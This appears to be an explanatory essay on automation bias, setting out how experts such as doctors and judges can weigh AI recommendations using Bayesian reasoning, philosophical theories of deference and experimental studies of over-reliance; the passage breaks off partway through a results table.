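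A "no tumour" label from the same system deserves much more deference. Of the 860 patients it does not flag, only 5 have a tumour, or about 0.6%. The system's overall accuracy of 90% does not reveal this difference, and it is lower than the 95% a doctor would achieve by calling every patient healthy without looking at any scans.

The same reasoning applies in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes how probability theory helps expose mistakes in assessing trial evidence, such as neglecting base rates.

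### Adding what the expert has found

Further evidence is easier to add if the doctor works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9, and 50% to odds of 1. Writing out Bayes' rule for "tumour" and for "no tumour" and dividing one by the other gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

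The term in brackets is a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For the system's flag, this ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

Now suppose the prior is 10%, the system flags the scan, and the doctor has a blood result that is four times as likely in patients without a tumour as in patients with one. The blood result has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so the posterior odds are 1/9 × 9 × 1/4 = 1/4, which is a 20% probability of a tumour. Out of 1,000 patients, the system flags 90 with a tumour and 90 without. If the blood result occurs in 20% of patients with a tumour and 80% of those without, 90 patients have both the flag and the result, and 18 of them (20%) have a tumour.

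The doctor can reasonably believe that this patient has no tumour, but she would be wrong to disregard the algorithm's flag. The blood result alone would have lowered the probability of a tumour from 10% to under 3%, so the flag has made a tumour about seven times as probable as she would otherwise have thought.

#### When both have read the same image

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the patient has a tumour, meaning that once this is known, the blood result does not help to predict the system's label. This is plausible for a blood test and a scan, but much less so when the doctor and the system look at the same image, because a harmless shadow that resembles a tumour may mislead both.

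Suppose the doctor reads scans as well as the system, with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and the prior is 10%. Among 1,000 patients, if their errors are independent, the doctor and the system both flag 81 of the 100 who are ill and 9 of the 900 who are healthy. If their errors overlap heavily, they might both flag 88 of the ill and 72 of the healthy, although each still makes as many mistakes as before.

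| Out of 1,000 patients | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged by both | 81 | 88 |
| Healthy patients flagged by both | 9 | 72 |
| Probability of a tumour when both flag the scan | 90% | 55% |
| Disagreements | 180 | 40 |

Either reading alone would put the probability at 50%. A second reading raises it to 90% if its errors are independent, but only to 55% if it mostly repeats the doctor's errors. A doctor who multiplied the two likelihood ratios, 9 by 9, in the latter case would be far too confident.

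The correct formula uses the likelihood ratio that the recommendation has among patients for whom the doctor has made the same finding, *F*:

posterior odds = prior odds × [P(*F* | *H*) ÷ P(*F* | not *H*)] × [P(*R* | *F*, *H*) ÷ P(*R* | *F*, not *H*)]

When the errors overlap, the system flags 88 of the 90 ill patients and 72 of the 90 healthy patients whom the doctor flagged. The last ratio is therefore 88/72, or about 1.2, instead of 9.

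This ratio can also be exactly 1, in which case the doctor should ignore the recommendation. For example, if she sees a surgical clip on the scan and knows that the system flags nearly every scan with a clip, whether or not there is a tumour, the clip fully explains the flag. The ratio can also be higher than the system's general record suggests. If a system is especially good at finding the small tumours that doctors overlook, its flag is stronger evidence after a doctor has found nothing than on an average scan.

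### Adopting an adviser's probability

Many systems output a probability instead of a label, and philosophers have a simple model for advice of this kind. In his paper *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Elga uses the example of a weather forecaster. If her probability for rain is 60%, then his should be 60% too. He treats her as an *expert*, a term he adapts from the philosopher Haim Gaifman. For a hypothesis *H* and any probability *x*, the expert principle is:

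P(*H* | the expert's probability for *H* is *x*) = *x*

Elga explains that someone who follows this principle defers to the expert in two respects, assuming that she has all the information they have and more, and that she draws the right conclusions from it. Either assumption can be wrong, since a forecaster may have excellent data but be too drunk to interpret it, or may reason perfectly but lack an important fact.

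Elga's example of a missing fact is that he has secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain. The forecaster, who does not know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should not adopt her figure, but he should not ignore it either. He should believe what she would believe if someone told her about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats in this way a *guru*:

P(*H* | the adviser has probabilities P′) = P′(*H* | *X*)

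Here *X* is the information that the person has and the adviser lacks. A forecaster can answer "what if someone had seeded the clouds?", but a system that reads scans may be unable to take in a patient's medical history, in which case the doctor has to adjust for it herself. She can multiply the system's odds by the likelihood ratio of the history among patients with similar scans. If the system gives a 30% probability of a tumour, which is odds of 3/7, and the history is three times as likely in patients without a tumour as in those with one, the new odds are 1/7 and the probability is 12.5%.

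Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable. If his weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, Elga would conclude that something was wrong with her. A radiologist can apply the same test to a system that gives a 99% probability of a broken wrist for a picture of a knee. People should also be less than certain of their ability to pick good advisers.

Elga argues that someone who regards an adviser as exactly as good as themselves on a question should give both assessments equal weight. This applies to the doctor and the system with equal error rates, who are each right in 20 of the 40 disagreements with overlapping errors. Even with equal weight, one answer can be more likely than the other. Tumours are rare in this group, so the "no tumour" reading is correct in 36 of the 40 disagreements, whoever made it.

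Elga also argues that it would be absurd to reject the equal-weight view by noting one's disagreements with an adviser, assuming that the adviser made most of the mistakes, and concluding that one is better than the adviser. Experts who seldom learn how their cases turned out are particularly prone to this error. A judge who counts every risk score she disagrees with as a mistake will soon believe that the system is poor, without checking any outcomes.

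### What a probability already contains

A doctor can adopt a system's probability as her own only if it is *calibrated*. This means that about 30% of the patients to whom the system gives a 30% probability have the condition, and likewise for other values. A number between 0 and 1 is not necessarily calibrated. A neural network's "confidence" score usually comes from a function called softmax, which turns the network's final outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. Mikhaylova and colleagues note that people commonly interpret this score as the probability that the case belongs to the predicted class. Comparing the scores with real outcomes can test that interpretation.

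A doctor given only a label must combine it with a prior, whereas a calibrated probability already includes the base rate of the population for which it is calibrated. Combining it with that base rate again would count the base rate twice. If 10% of patients in that population have a tumour and the system gives this patient a 50% probability, the answer is 50%. Multiplying the odds by 1/9 again would give 10%, as if the scan had added no information. Base rate neglect therefore explains over-reliance on labels better than over-reliance on calibrated probabilities. A doctor who accepts a calibrated figure unchanged has not neglected the base rate, though she may have neglected other things.

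The base rate does become a problem when the system is used in a different population. Developers often train systems on collections in which half of the cases have the condition, so that there are enough examples to learn from, while in the clinic it may be only 5%. The system's odds equal the training population's prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the scan. To correct them, the doctor divides by the old prior odds and multiplies by the new ones:

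corrected odds = system's odds × (local prior odds ÷ training prior odds)

If the system gives 90%, its odds are 9. The training odds are 1 and the local odds are 1/19, so the corrected odds are 9/19, a probability of about 32%. The label with a likelihood ratio of 9 gives the same result, because moving from a prior of 50% to a probability of 90% also takes a likelihood ratio of 9.

The correction assumes that tumours and healthy tissue each look the same in both places. If the training scans came from a cancer hospital with mostly advanced cases, small early tumours at a local clinic may be harder to detect, and adjusting the base rate will not fix that. The doctor should also avoid correcting for something the system has already used. If the patient's age was one of its inputs, raising the probability because the patient is old counts age twice.

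A doctor's extra information can also be useful when the system is well calibrated. Suppose a system that ignores age gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a tumour, and 60 of them have one. The system is perfectly calibrated for this group. But if half of the patients are young and only 10 of the young patients have a tumour, the right figure is 10% for a young patient and 50% for an old one. Like Elga's cloud-seeder, a doctor who knows this has a relevant fact that the adviser lacks.

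Forensic systems may report the strength of evidence directly, for example by giving a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of two samples having come from the same person. The reported ratio is a piece of advice, so a juror has to decide how far to trust it rather than simply multiply her prior odds by it. Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, emphasise that those who receive a forensic expert's report must judge its weight. They credit a series of papers by Morris in the 1970s with a general framework for doing so.

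Test results can make that judgement more concrete. Suppose a laboratory runs the system on 1,000 pairs of samples from the same person and 1,000 pairs from different people. The system gives a ratio of around 1,000 for 200 of the matching pairs and 4 of the others. It is therefore 50 times more likely to give that ratio for a matching pair, so 50 is a better estimate of the strength of the evidence. That estimate is still rather uncertain because it rests on only four errors.

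### Advisers who doubt themselves or are overconfident

The expert principle also runs into difficulty when the adviser is uncertain about her own expertise. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such an expert *modest*. For example, the best forecaster in the country may be only 70% sure that her current probabilities are the best available. Someone who wants to defer to the best forecaster supposes that these probabilities are the best available, and under the principle must adopt all of them, including the 70%. They would then be only 70% sure of what they had just supposed to be true.

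The philosopher Ned Hall and others proposed a repair in the 1990s. The modest expert lacks the information that these are the expert's opinions, so one should adopt the opinions she would have if she learned it, much as Elga recommends for the cloud-seeder. Dorst and colleagues call this principle New Reflection. They agree that deference requires it but show that it is too weak to explain what deference is.

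Their counterexample has two possibilities, *a* and *b*. The supposed expert gives whichever one is true a probability of only 20%. Someone who thinks the two equally likely would do better to ignore her, since she always favours the wrong one. Yet this person satisfies New Reflection. Anyone who learns what the expert's opinions are can work out which possibility is true. The expert could do the same if she learned what her own opinions were, so their informed opinions match. New Reflection applies only to these informed opinions and not to her actual ones, which are always misleading.

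Dorst and colleagues suggest a more practical criterion, on which deferring to an expert means preferring that any decision be made with her probabilities instead of one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than one's own by every reasonable measure, and also to a principle they call Total Trust. Total Trust replaces the exact match required by the expert principle with an inequality. For a yes-or-no hypothesis, it implies that if the expert's probability is at least *t*, one's own should be at least *t* as well.

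A system that reads scans usually assigns no probabilities to claims about its own expertise, so the puzzle about modesty hardly affects it. But the criterion is useful for systems that are somewhat miscalibrated. Dorst and colleagues give an abstract example that is easy to restate in medical terms. Suppose a system assesses 400 patients. It gives 100 of them a 100% probability of having a tumour, and all of them do. It gives another 100 a probability of 0%, and none of them do. It gives the remaining 200 a probability of 60%, but only half of them have a tumour.

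A doctor with no other information would put every patient at 50%. She should not adopt the system's 60%, because the true figure for those patients is 50%. But if she had to choose between deciding alone and basing every decision on the system's probabilities, she should choose the system. If both kinds of error are equally bad, classifying everyone the system puts above 50% as ill would be correct for 300 patients, while she would be correct for only 200. The system also does better if one kind of error is worse than the other.

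The essay *local trust* makes the same point with Alice, an adviser who is overconfident when she gives a probability of 75%, though it is still better to let her decide. In that example, the choice of whether to let her decide comes before anyone learns what she thinks. But if the doctor can see each probability and knows about the flaw, she can do better by treating 60% as 50% than by handing over the decision. Someone who follows a system they know is imperfect is therefore not necessarily over-relying on it, but they may be if they know how to correct it and don't.

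### Whether advice replaces one's own reasons

Under Bayes' rule, the doctor combines the recommendation with everything else she knows. Some philosophers think this is the wrong way to treat an authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, reviews the debate and applies it to artificial intelligence. Linda Zagzebski defends preemptionism, the view that a recognised authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons for or against a belief. On this view, a patient who learns a diagnosis from a good doctor should accept it instead of combining it with what he has read online. Jennifer Lackey and others defend a *total evidence* view, on which the authority's judgement is a weighty reason to be considered along with the person's other reasons.

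The main argument for replacement, which Lange traces to Zagzebski and Joseph Raz, is that if an authority has a reliably better track record than someone, that person will be right most often by always agreeing with it. Any compromise would pull the answer towards the less reliable party. This is convincing when the person has nothing to add. If a doctor's estimate of 50% is only a vaguer reading of the same scan for which a well-calibrated system gives 90%, settling on 70% is less accurate than accepting the 90%.

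The argument fails if the person has information that the authority has not used. Adjusting correctly for that information makes the answer more accurate on average, however good the authority is. Preemptionists could reply that people do not adjust well. The radiologist with the 100 scans, for instance, did slightly worse by choosing when to follow the system than she would have by always following it. Someone who adjusts badly can therefore do better by replacing their own judgment with the authority's, even though combining the evidence correctly would be better still.

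Lange argues that the usual objections to preemptionism become more serious when the authority is an AI system. Authorities do not know everything, but a system's impressive statistics may lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Lackey objects that people who replace their own reasons with an authority's cannot easily notice that they have been trusting a bad one. Lange thinks a bad system is even harder to notice because it does not hesitate as a human adviser might. Other critics object that preemption cuts people off from their grounds for belief. A doctor who drops her medical reasoning in favour of an unexplained label has no reasons left except that the system is usually right.

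Some preemptionists could accept that last result, because knowing that a source is usually right is a good reason to believe it. People rely on thermometers, for example, without understanding how they work. The objection about bad authorities seems more damaging. If the system begins to miss obvious fractures after a software update, a doctor who still forms her own view can notice the errors, while one who has stopped doing so will find out only from what happens to the patients.

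Lange's own version of the total evidence view makes deference the default. Users should withhold or reconsider it when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange's conditions are sensible warning signs, and the last corresponds to Elga's missing information. The doctor can use them to recognise when to stop and think, but she still needs something like Bayes' rule to work out how much a warning should count. The blood result is a reason that the system did not consider. With a 10% prior and a likelihood ratio of 9 for the system's recommendation, it is enough to make a tumour improbable. If the system's likelihood ratio were 99, the same blood result would leave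 the probability of a tumour at about 73%, and she should still believe the recommendation.

### When to follow advice against one's own view

Believing that a recommendation is probably wrong is not always a reason to reject it. The doctor may think a tumour unlikely and order a biopsy anyway, because missing a tumour would be much worse than an unnecessary procedure. If *p* is the probability of a tumour, the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* times the cost of a miss. The expected cost of the biopsy is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. She should therefore act when:

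*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the doctor should follow the system's flag when the probability of a tumour is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, so the doctor whose blood result leaves a 20% chance of a tumour should follow the flag.

With the same costs, she should sometimes overrule the system. Suppose the prior is again 10% and she has a finding that is twenty times more likely if there is a tumour than if there isn't, but the system's label is "no tumour", which has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. The odds of a tumour are 1/9 × 20 × 1/9, or about 1/4. The probability is therefore about 20%, as before, and she should again order the biopsy, this time against the recommendation. An observer who did not know the costs might accuse her of over-reliance in one case and under-reliance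 in the other, although she reasoned the same way in both.

In criminal justice, a false alarm may be the worse error. If a judge considers jailing a harmless defendant nine times as bad as releasing a dangerous one, she needs a probability above 90% that the defendant is dangerous to justify jail. With a prior of 10%, a flag from a system with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises that probability only to 50%. How to weigh the two errors is a moral and legal question that data about the system cannot answer.

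The more accurate a system is, the stronger the contrary evidence should be before an expert overrules it. If the prior probability of a tumour is 10%, for example, the system's accuracy determines how many times likelier a doctor's contrary finding must be without a tumour than with one before she should reject the flag.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Strength needed if errors are equally bad | Strength needed if a miss is nine times as bad |
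|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | about 2 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 11 | 99 |

If missing a tumour and raising a false alarm are equally bad, any contrary evidence justifies rejecting a flag from the least accurate of these systems. To reject a flag from the most accurate, the doctor needs a finding more than eleven times as likely in patients without a tumour as in patients with one. Few observations that doctors make by eye are likely to be that decisive. As systems improve, experts should therefore follow advice they disagree with in more cases.

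It also matters which kind of accuracy improves. If recall rises from 90% to 99% while the false-positive rate stays at 10%, the likelihood ratio of a flag increases only from 9 to 9.9. If the false-positive rate falls from 10% to 1% instead, the ratio rises to 90. "No tumour" labels, by contrast, become more reliable mainly through better recall. So if a new version finds more tumours, doctors have good reason to trust its negative results more, but little new reason to trust its flags.

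An expert should follow contrary advice when the case resembles those on which the system performed well, and when her own evidence, beyond what the system has already used, is too weak to bring the probability back across the decision threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of error would be. It is hardest to find out how well the system performs when she disagrees with it. In the example with overlapping errors, the system finds 90% of all tumours but only 2 of the 10 that the doctor missed. It raises false alarms for only about 2% of the healthy patients she has cleared, so a flag still has a likelihood ratio of 9. If that false-alarm rate were 10%, the ratio would be only 2. A hospital could measure both rates by having doctors record their own reading before they see the recommendation, and later comparing the two with the confirmed diagnosis.

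## Not checking: attention, effort and the recommendation as a shortcut

A doctor can use Bayes' rule to decide how much a contrary blood result should count only if she has read the result. The simplest way to over-rely on a recommendation is to stop looking for other information after receiving it. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug for a patient with kidney disease, and the hospital's software raises no alert. Without the software, she would have looked up whether the drug is safe for someone with that condition. Instead, she takes the lack of an alert to mean that it is safe and moves on to the next drug. She never considers whether the kidney disease matters, which is different from considering it and giving it too little weight.

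This is what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. A wrong alert or the absence of an alert can end the search, so the same process can produce both commission and omission errors.

### The cue as a substitute for searching

Mosier and Skitka describe the automated cue as a shortcut, or heuristic, meaning a rule of thumb that usually gives a good enough answer for little effort, such as picking the restaurant with the longest queue. Jovchevski and colleagues trace this account to the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, which holds that people tend to put as little mental effort into a decision as they can. A pilot could therefore follow a bad automated instruction to save effort, without believing that computers are especially clever.

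In Skitka's joystick experiment, students with an automated aid missed far more unannounced events than students without one, which fits this account. The questionnaires participants filled in afterwards also fit it. The more strongly they agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, the more of its wrong instructions they had followed (a correlation of 0.66) and the more unannounced events they had missed (0.44). But these figures come from only 39 people, and someone who had noticed themselves relying on the aid might describe it that way later.

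It is not clear that using the aid as a shortcut saved participants any attention or effort. Those with the aid kept the joystick on target no better than those without it, rated the task as equally difficult and reported just as much effort. Any saving may have been too small to detect, since checking a gauge took only a glance.

A second crew member did not help either. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, in which the co-pilot shared the monitoring while also doing multiplication problems. On average, crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and neither figure differed measurably between individuals and pairs. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction also made no measurable difference. Perhaps each member of a pair left the checking to the other, although the multiplication would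 also have kept the co-pilot busy.

These error counts cannot show whether participants overlooked the gauges or saw them and disbelieved them. Skitka tried to find out with written scenarios in which nobody could miss the gauges. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer recommended shutting down engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. If people tend to discount gauges, the students should have favoured the computer overall. But their average score was 0.01, where following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1. In most choices, they followed whichever source was more reliable. In a similar scenario about a car, 69 other students averaged −0.01.

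Skitka concluded that the commission errors at the joystick came from a failure to check. The scenarios show that people with no general preference for computers might still make such errors. They are weaker evidence about what happened at the joystick, because choosing the larger of two percentages on paper is much easier than noticing a contradiction while steering. Scores in the engine scenario also clustered around +0.33 and −0.33, so some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, a split that the average hides.

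Whether people fail to check may also depend on how hard the evidence is to get. Jovchevski and colleagues describe earlier work by Skitka's group in which all the relevant data were easy to see, and belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted who would follow its wrong recommendations. In a 2000 paper, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found only a relatively weak link between the two. They argued that attention and effort matter far more when information is harder to obtain. If they are right, effort better explains why a doctor doesn't check old scans that have to be requested from another hospital than why a doctor doesn't check scans on the next monitor.

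### Where attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combines research on complacency and automation bias in a single model based on attention. An operator has limited attention, and a system that has worked well for months seems to need little of it. If the operator also has to steer and answer the radio, those tasks take up attention that might otherwise have gone to the instruments. Usually nothing goes wrong, which gives the operator even less reason to look next time. When the system finally fails, the operator may not attend to a contradictory reading in plain view.

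In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, people can stop checking without deciding to. They describe complacency and automation bias as conscious or unconscious responses to trusting a system too much. In their account, this trust changes what people attend to before they have compared the recommendation with anything else.

Researchers can test part of the model by recording which information people consult. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites two 2008 studies by Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and others, in which people who looked at less of the information needed to verify an automated diagnostic aid made more commission errors.

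In later experiments by Manzey's group, some participants looked at all the necessary information and still followed the wrong advice. Lyell and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and relate it to inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in full view because attention is elsewhere. For example, a driver can look both ways at a junction and still pull out in front of a motorcycle. The heuristic account also allows for people following wrong advice after looking at the information. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes a passage in which Skitka and colleagues suggest that automated cues may discourage people from thinking hard about information they already have, as well as from seeking more.

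Errors are hard to classify when a person looks at contrary evidence without taking it in. A record of clicks would show that the person consulted the evidence, which makes the error look like strong automation bias. But if the evidence never registered, it had no more influence than if the person had never opened it. Researchers can ask participants afterwards what the evidence showed. Anyone who reports it correctly but still followed the advice probably took it in.

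The time people spend looking is also an ambiguous measure of checking. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring with an AI system, the experimenters made some participants aware that the system could make errors. They spent an average of 121 seconds on one level of the system's information, compared with 234 seconds in the control group. Yet they spent longer on that level's detailed pages (74 seconds against 48) and clicked on them more often (22 times against 12). They therefore checked less by the first measure but more by the other two. The groups had only about 30 members each and varied widely, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

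### How hard the recommendation is to verify

A 2017 systematic review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that automation bias can occur even when people have only one task, which suggests that competing tasks are not the whole explanation. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the review includes evidence of this in cancer detection, computerised readings of heart traces and clinical decision support.

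Automation bias appeared in some single tasks but not others. Lyell and Coiera proposed that the difference lies in *verification complexity*, or how hard it is to check that the system is working correctly. This complexity seems to add up when someone does several tasks at once, which would explain why earlier researchers associated the bias with multitasking. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, read Lyell and Coiera's review as showing that the bias depends more on mental load than on multitasking itself.

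Mammography illustrates why experts can fail to check a recommendation even when they have only one task. A radiologist may have nothing to do except read the scan. But to verify that the software was right to leave an area unmarked, she has to search that area herself, which is the work the software might have seemed to make unnecessary.

#### The e-prescribing experiment

Lyell and colleagues tested whether medical students over-rely on prescribing alerts. The 120 students, all in the last two years of their degree, prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was clearly unsafe for that patient. For three patients, the software gave no alerts and the students knew that it was not checking for errors. For another three, it correctly warned about the unsafe drug. For the remaining three, it gave no alert about the unsafe drug and a false alert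 about a safe one.

The students could open a standard drug reference from the medication chart, the order form or the alert. The experimenters told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check.

| Alerts | Students missed the unsafe drug | Students withheld the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
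| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Compared with having no alerts, incorrect alerts increased missed errors by 28.7 percentage points and withheld safe drugs by 56.9 points. The 77.8% of errors missed with incorrect alerts would be a misleading measure of over-reliance, because the students missed almost half of the unsafe drugs even without alerts. The increase in withheld drugs is more striking, because students seldom withheld a safe drug without an alert but did so in nearly two thirds of cases after a false one.

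Students who checked the drug reference could discover the mistake. Many of those who overrode a false alert explained that the reference did not list the supposed problem. The error rates alone are not enough to determine how many of the others never opened the reference and how many read it but followed the alert anyway.

Lyell and colleagues also varied the difficulty. Some cases had 17 pieces of information and eight drugs to prescribe; others had six and three. In some of the shorter cases, the software interrupted students and made them calculate a dose before they could continue. Neither change had a measurable effect on automation bias. However, without alerts, students missed 48.3% of the unsafe drugs in the long cases and 45.8% in the short ones, so the long cases were hardly any harder and the experiment provided little evidence about whether difficulty matters.

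### When it makes sense not to check

Checks take time that an expert could spend on something else. A doctor who looked up every drug would see fewer patients, and if the software is rarely wrong, most of those look-ups would only confirm its recommendations. Skipping a check may therefore be a sensible way to save time, even if the recommendation turns out to be wrong.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the recommendation is to be wrong (*p*), how likely the check is to reveal the error and lead the person to correct it (*d*), the harm this would prevent (*L*), and the cost of the check (*c*). The expected value of the check is:

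*p* × *d* × *L* − *c*

If the result is positive, the person should check. If checking sometimes leads people to reject good advice, *c* should also include the expected harm from that.

Suppose a look-up takes one minute and catches nine out of ten errors. If the software is wrong about one prescription in 20, a doctor who checks everything catches one error for every 22 minutes of checking. If it is wrong about one in 200, each caught error takes 3.7 hours, and at one in 2,000 it takes 37 hours. Four hours of a doctor's time is little to spend on preventing a fatal overdose, but a lot to spend on avoiding a slightly more expensive brand of the same drug.

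Even unchecked advice can be better than none. If missed and withheld drugs count equally, the students in Lyell and colleagues' study made about 57 errors per 100 patients without alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with incorrect ones. At those rates, alerts would have reduced errors overall as long as the software was wrong for fewer than about a third of patients. This estimate assumes the students would have behaved the same way at other failure rates. The comparison also doesn't show whether they would have made even fewer errors by using the alerts and checking them.

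#### Why better systems lead to fewer checks

Lyell and colleagues warn that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, leaving clinicians less able to notice when it fails. The cost-benefit account also predicts fewer checks, because a lower *p* makes each check less valuable. Patients are not necessarily worse off as a result.

Suppose software gets 50 out of 1,000 prescriptions wrong and a doctor checks 80% of them at random. If her checks always work, she can expect to miss 10 errors. After an upgrade, the software gets five wrong and she cuts her checks to 20%, so she can expect to miss four. Fewer patients receive the wrong drug, even though the share of failures she notices has fallen from 80% to 20%, which looks like a severe increase in automation bias. An experiment that measures only how people respond to failures would not show this benefit.

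#### How to tell a saving from a bias

Someone who saves effort sensibly should check more often when an error could kill a patient, when the system is known to struggle with the type of case, or when a check takes only a second. If a recommendation simply ends the search for further information, these factors should make little difference. Experimenters could vary the stakes, the error rate and the time a check takes, and see whether people check more when the expected value of a check is higher.

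Skitka's engine scenario included a version of the stakes test, since the nearest airport was sometimes close and sometimes far. The distance had no effect on the students' choices. But they had already seen both sources, so there was nothing left to check. Shutting down the wrong engine was equally bad whichever source had led them to do it, and the more reliable source was the right choice at any distance.

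Her joystick experiment is harder to explain as a sensible way to save effort. Participants underrated the aid, so by their own estimates *p* was high, and *c* was only a glance. However, *L* was close to zero for students who were there for course credit. Lyell and colleagues asked their participants to act as if they were treating real patients, but a mistake harmed nobody. Laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate how often people skip checks when someone's life depends on them.

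A doctor who doesn't check a recommendation saves time, but the patient is the one harmed if it's wrong. Skipping the check might therefore suit the doctor even when checking has a clearly positive expected value for the two of them together. Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak automation bias with negligence, and argue that in high-stakes work it may be a moral failing because the expert hasn't taken due care. That seems fair if the doctor ignored the risk to the patient, but not if she took it into account and the check still wasn't worth making.

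A check can also reveal something useful about the system. Suppose a doctor looks up one prescription in 20 at random, and a software update raises the error rate from one in 200 to one in 10. She would expect to find an error after about 11 look-ups, or 220 prescriptions. Occasional random checks are therefore sensible even when checking any one prescription isn't worth a minute. Giving up checks altogether is probably not a sensible way to save effort, unless somebody else is monitoring the system.

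### Time pressure and workload

Under time pressure, checking a recommendation leaves less time for everything else. One would therefore expect people in a hurry to check less and rely on the system more, whether they are saving effort sensibly or have run out of attention. The evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2008 study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and a 2022 study in which they relied less.

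In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this once on their own and again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. Each time, they assessed half of the images under a time limit. The experts relied on the AI more when time was short. They abandoned correct estimates for wrong ones from the AI at a rate of about 7%. This was no more common under the time limit, but the resulting errors were larger.

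The experts made at most 560 estimates using the AI, so 7% is no more than about 40 cases. That is too few to rule out a modest effect of time pressure on how often they accepted bad advice. The AI also improved their performance overall and offset some of the damage time pressure did when they worked alone, so at least part of the extra reliance was probably reasonable.

The results may conflict partly because some advice takes longer to use. A label that appears immediately is the quickest answer available to someone in a hurry. If people have to wait for a recommendation or read a long explanation, going with their own first impression may be quicker.

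The findings on workload also conflict. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, and Lyell and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Bailey and Scerbo in which people monitored a system less well when monitoring it was more demanding. But they also cite a 2014 experiment by Kate Goddard and colleagues in which the difficulty of prescribing decisions had no effect on family doctors' commission errors.

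Too little work could also impair checking. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of it. If so, automating more of a job would not necessarily free up attention for checking. A radiologist who spends the afternoon confirming that normal scans are normal might miss a tumour because the work demands too little of her, and more time per scan would not necessarily help.

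## Checking and still deferring: trust, authority and self-doubt

Some people see evidence against a recommendation and still follow it. A doctor might read in the drug reference that a drug is safe for her patient, then withhold it because the software raised an alert. Telling her to check more would not help, because she has already checked. Jovchevski and colleagues classify such cases as strong automation bias and explain them as *deference*, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of who or what it comes from.

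### Trusting the system too much

The *overtrust account* holds that automation bias comes from trusting a system more than its capabilities warrant. The shortcut account mainly explains why people stop looking for evidence, but overtrust can also affect someone who has studied the evidence closely. A doctor who believes the software is almost never wrong may conclude that the drug reference is out of date or that she has misread it.

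Overtrust can lead to a bad decision even if the person reasons perfectly. In the earlier example, the system flagged a patient's scan but the blood result pointed away from a tumour. A doctor who takes the blood result fully into account but thinks the flag's likelihood ratio is 99, when it is really 9, will put the probability of a tumour at 73% instead of 20%.

Jovchevski and colleagues trace overtrust to good personal experience with a system and to its reputation. They describe a 2002 study by Mary Dzindolet and others in which most participants, before using either, expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. When the experimenters explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. The explanation may have made the errors easier to forgive.

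People can also defer to an adviser without believing it is right. In *Overtrust in Algorithms*, Schreck, Klingbeil and Grüzner (2023) compare this to Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people obeyed an authority against their better judgement as long as they were not responsible for the result. They also mention Solomon Asch's, in which some people conformed to a group they could see was wrong. A doctor might similarly follow an alert she thinks is mistaken because she can then put some of the blame on the software. Correcting her beliefs about its accuracy would not remove this reason to follow it. Jovchevski and colleagues set aside cases in which an institution makes it risky to disagree, since these need not involve any trust in the system.

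It would be unfair to call experts negligent if they have looked at the evidence, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias is still wrong because it undermines experts' autonomy and conflicts with their duty to exercise their own judgement when the stakes are high. They accept that deference can be rational, especially when a system is reliably and significantly better than people at a task that people cannot check.

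### An experiment with 28 pathology experts

Jovchevski and colleagues' main example of strong automation bias is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which experts estimated tumour-cell percentages first alone and then with a real AI system that identified and counted cells. Of the 28 experts, 25 were pathologists and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. For half of the images, the experts had to give their estimate within ten seconds.

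On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth when they had the AI's help.

| Average error in percentage points | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
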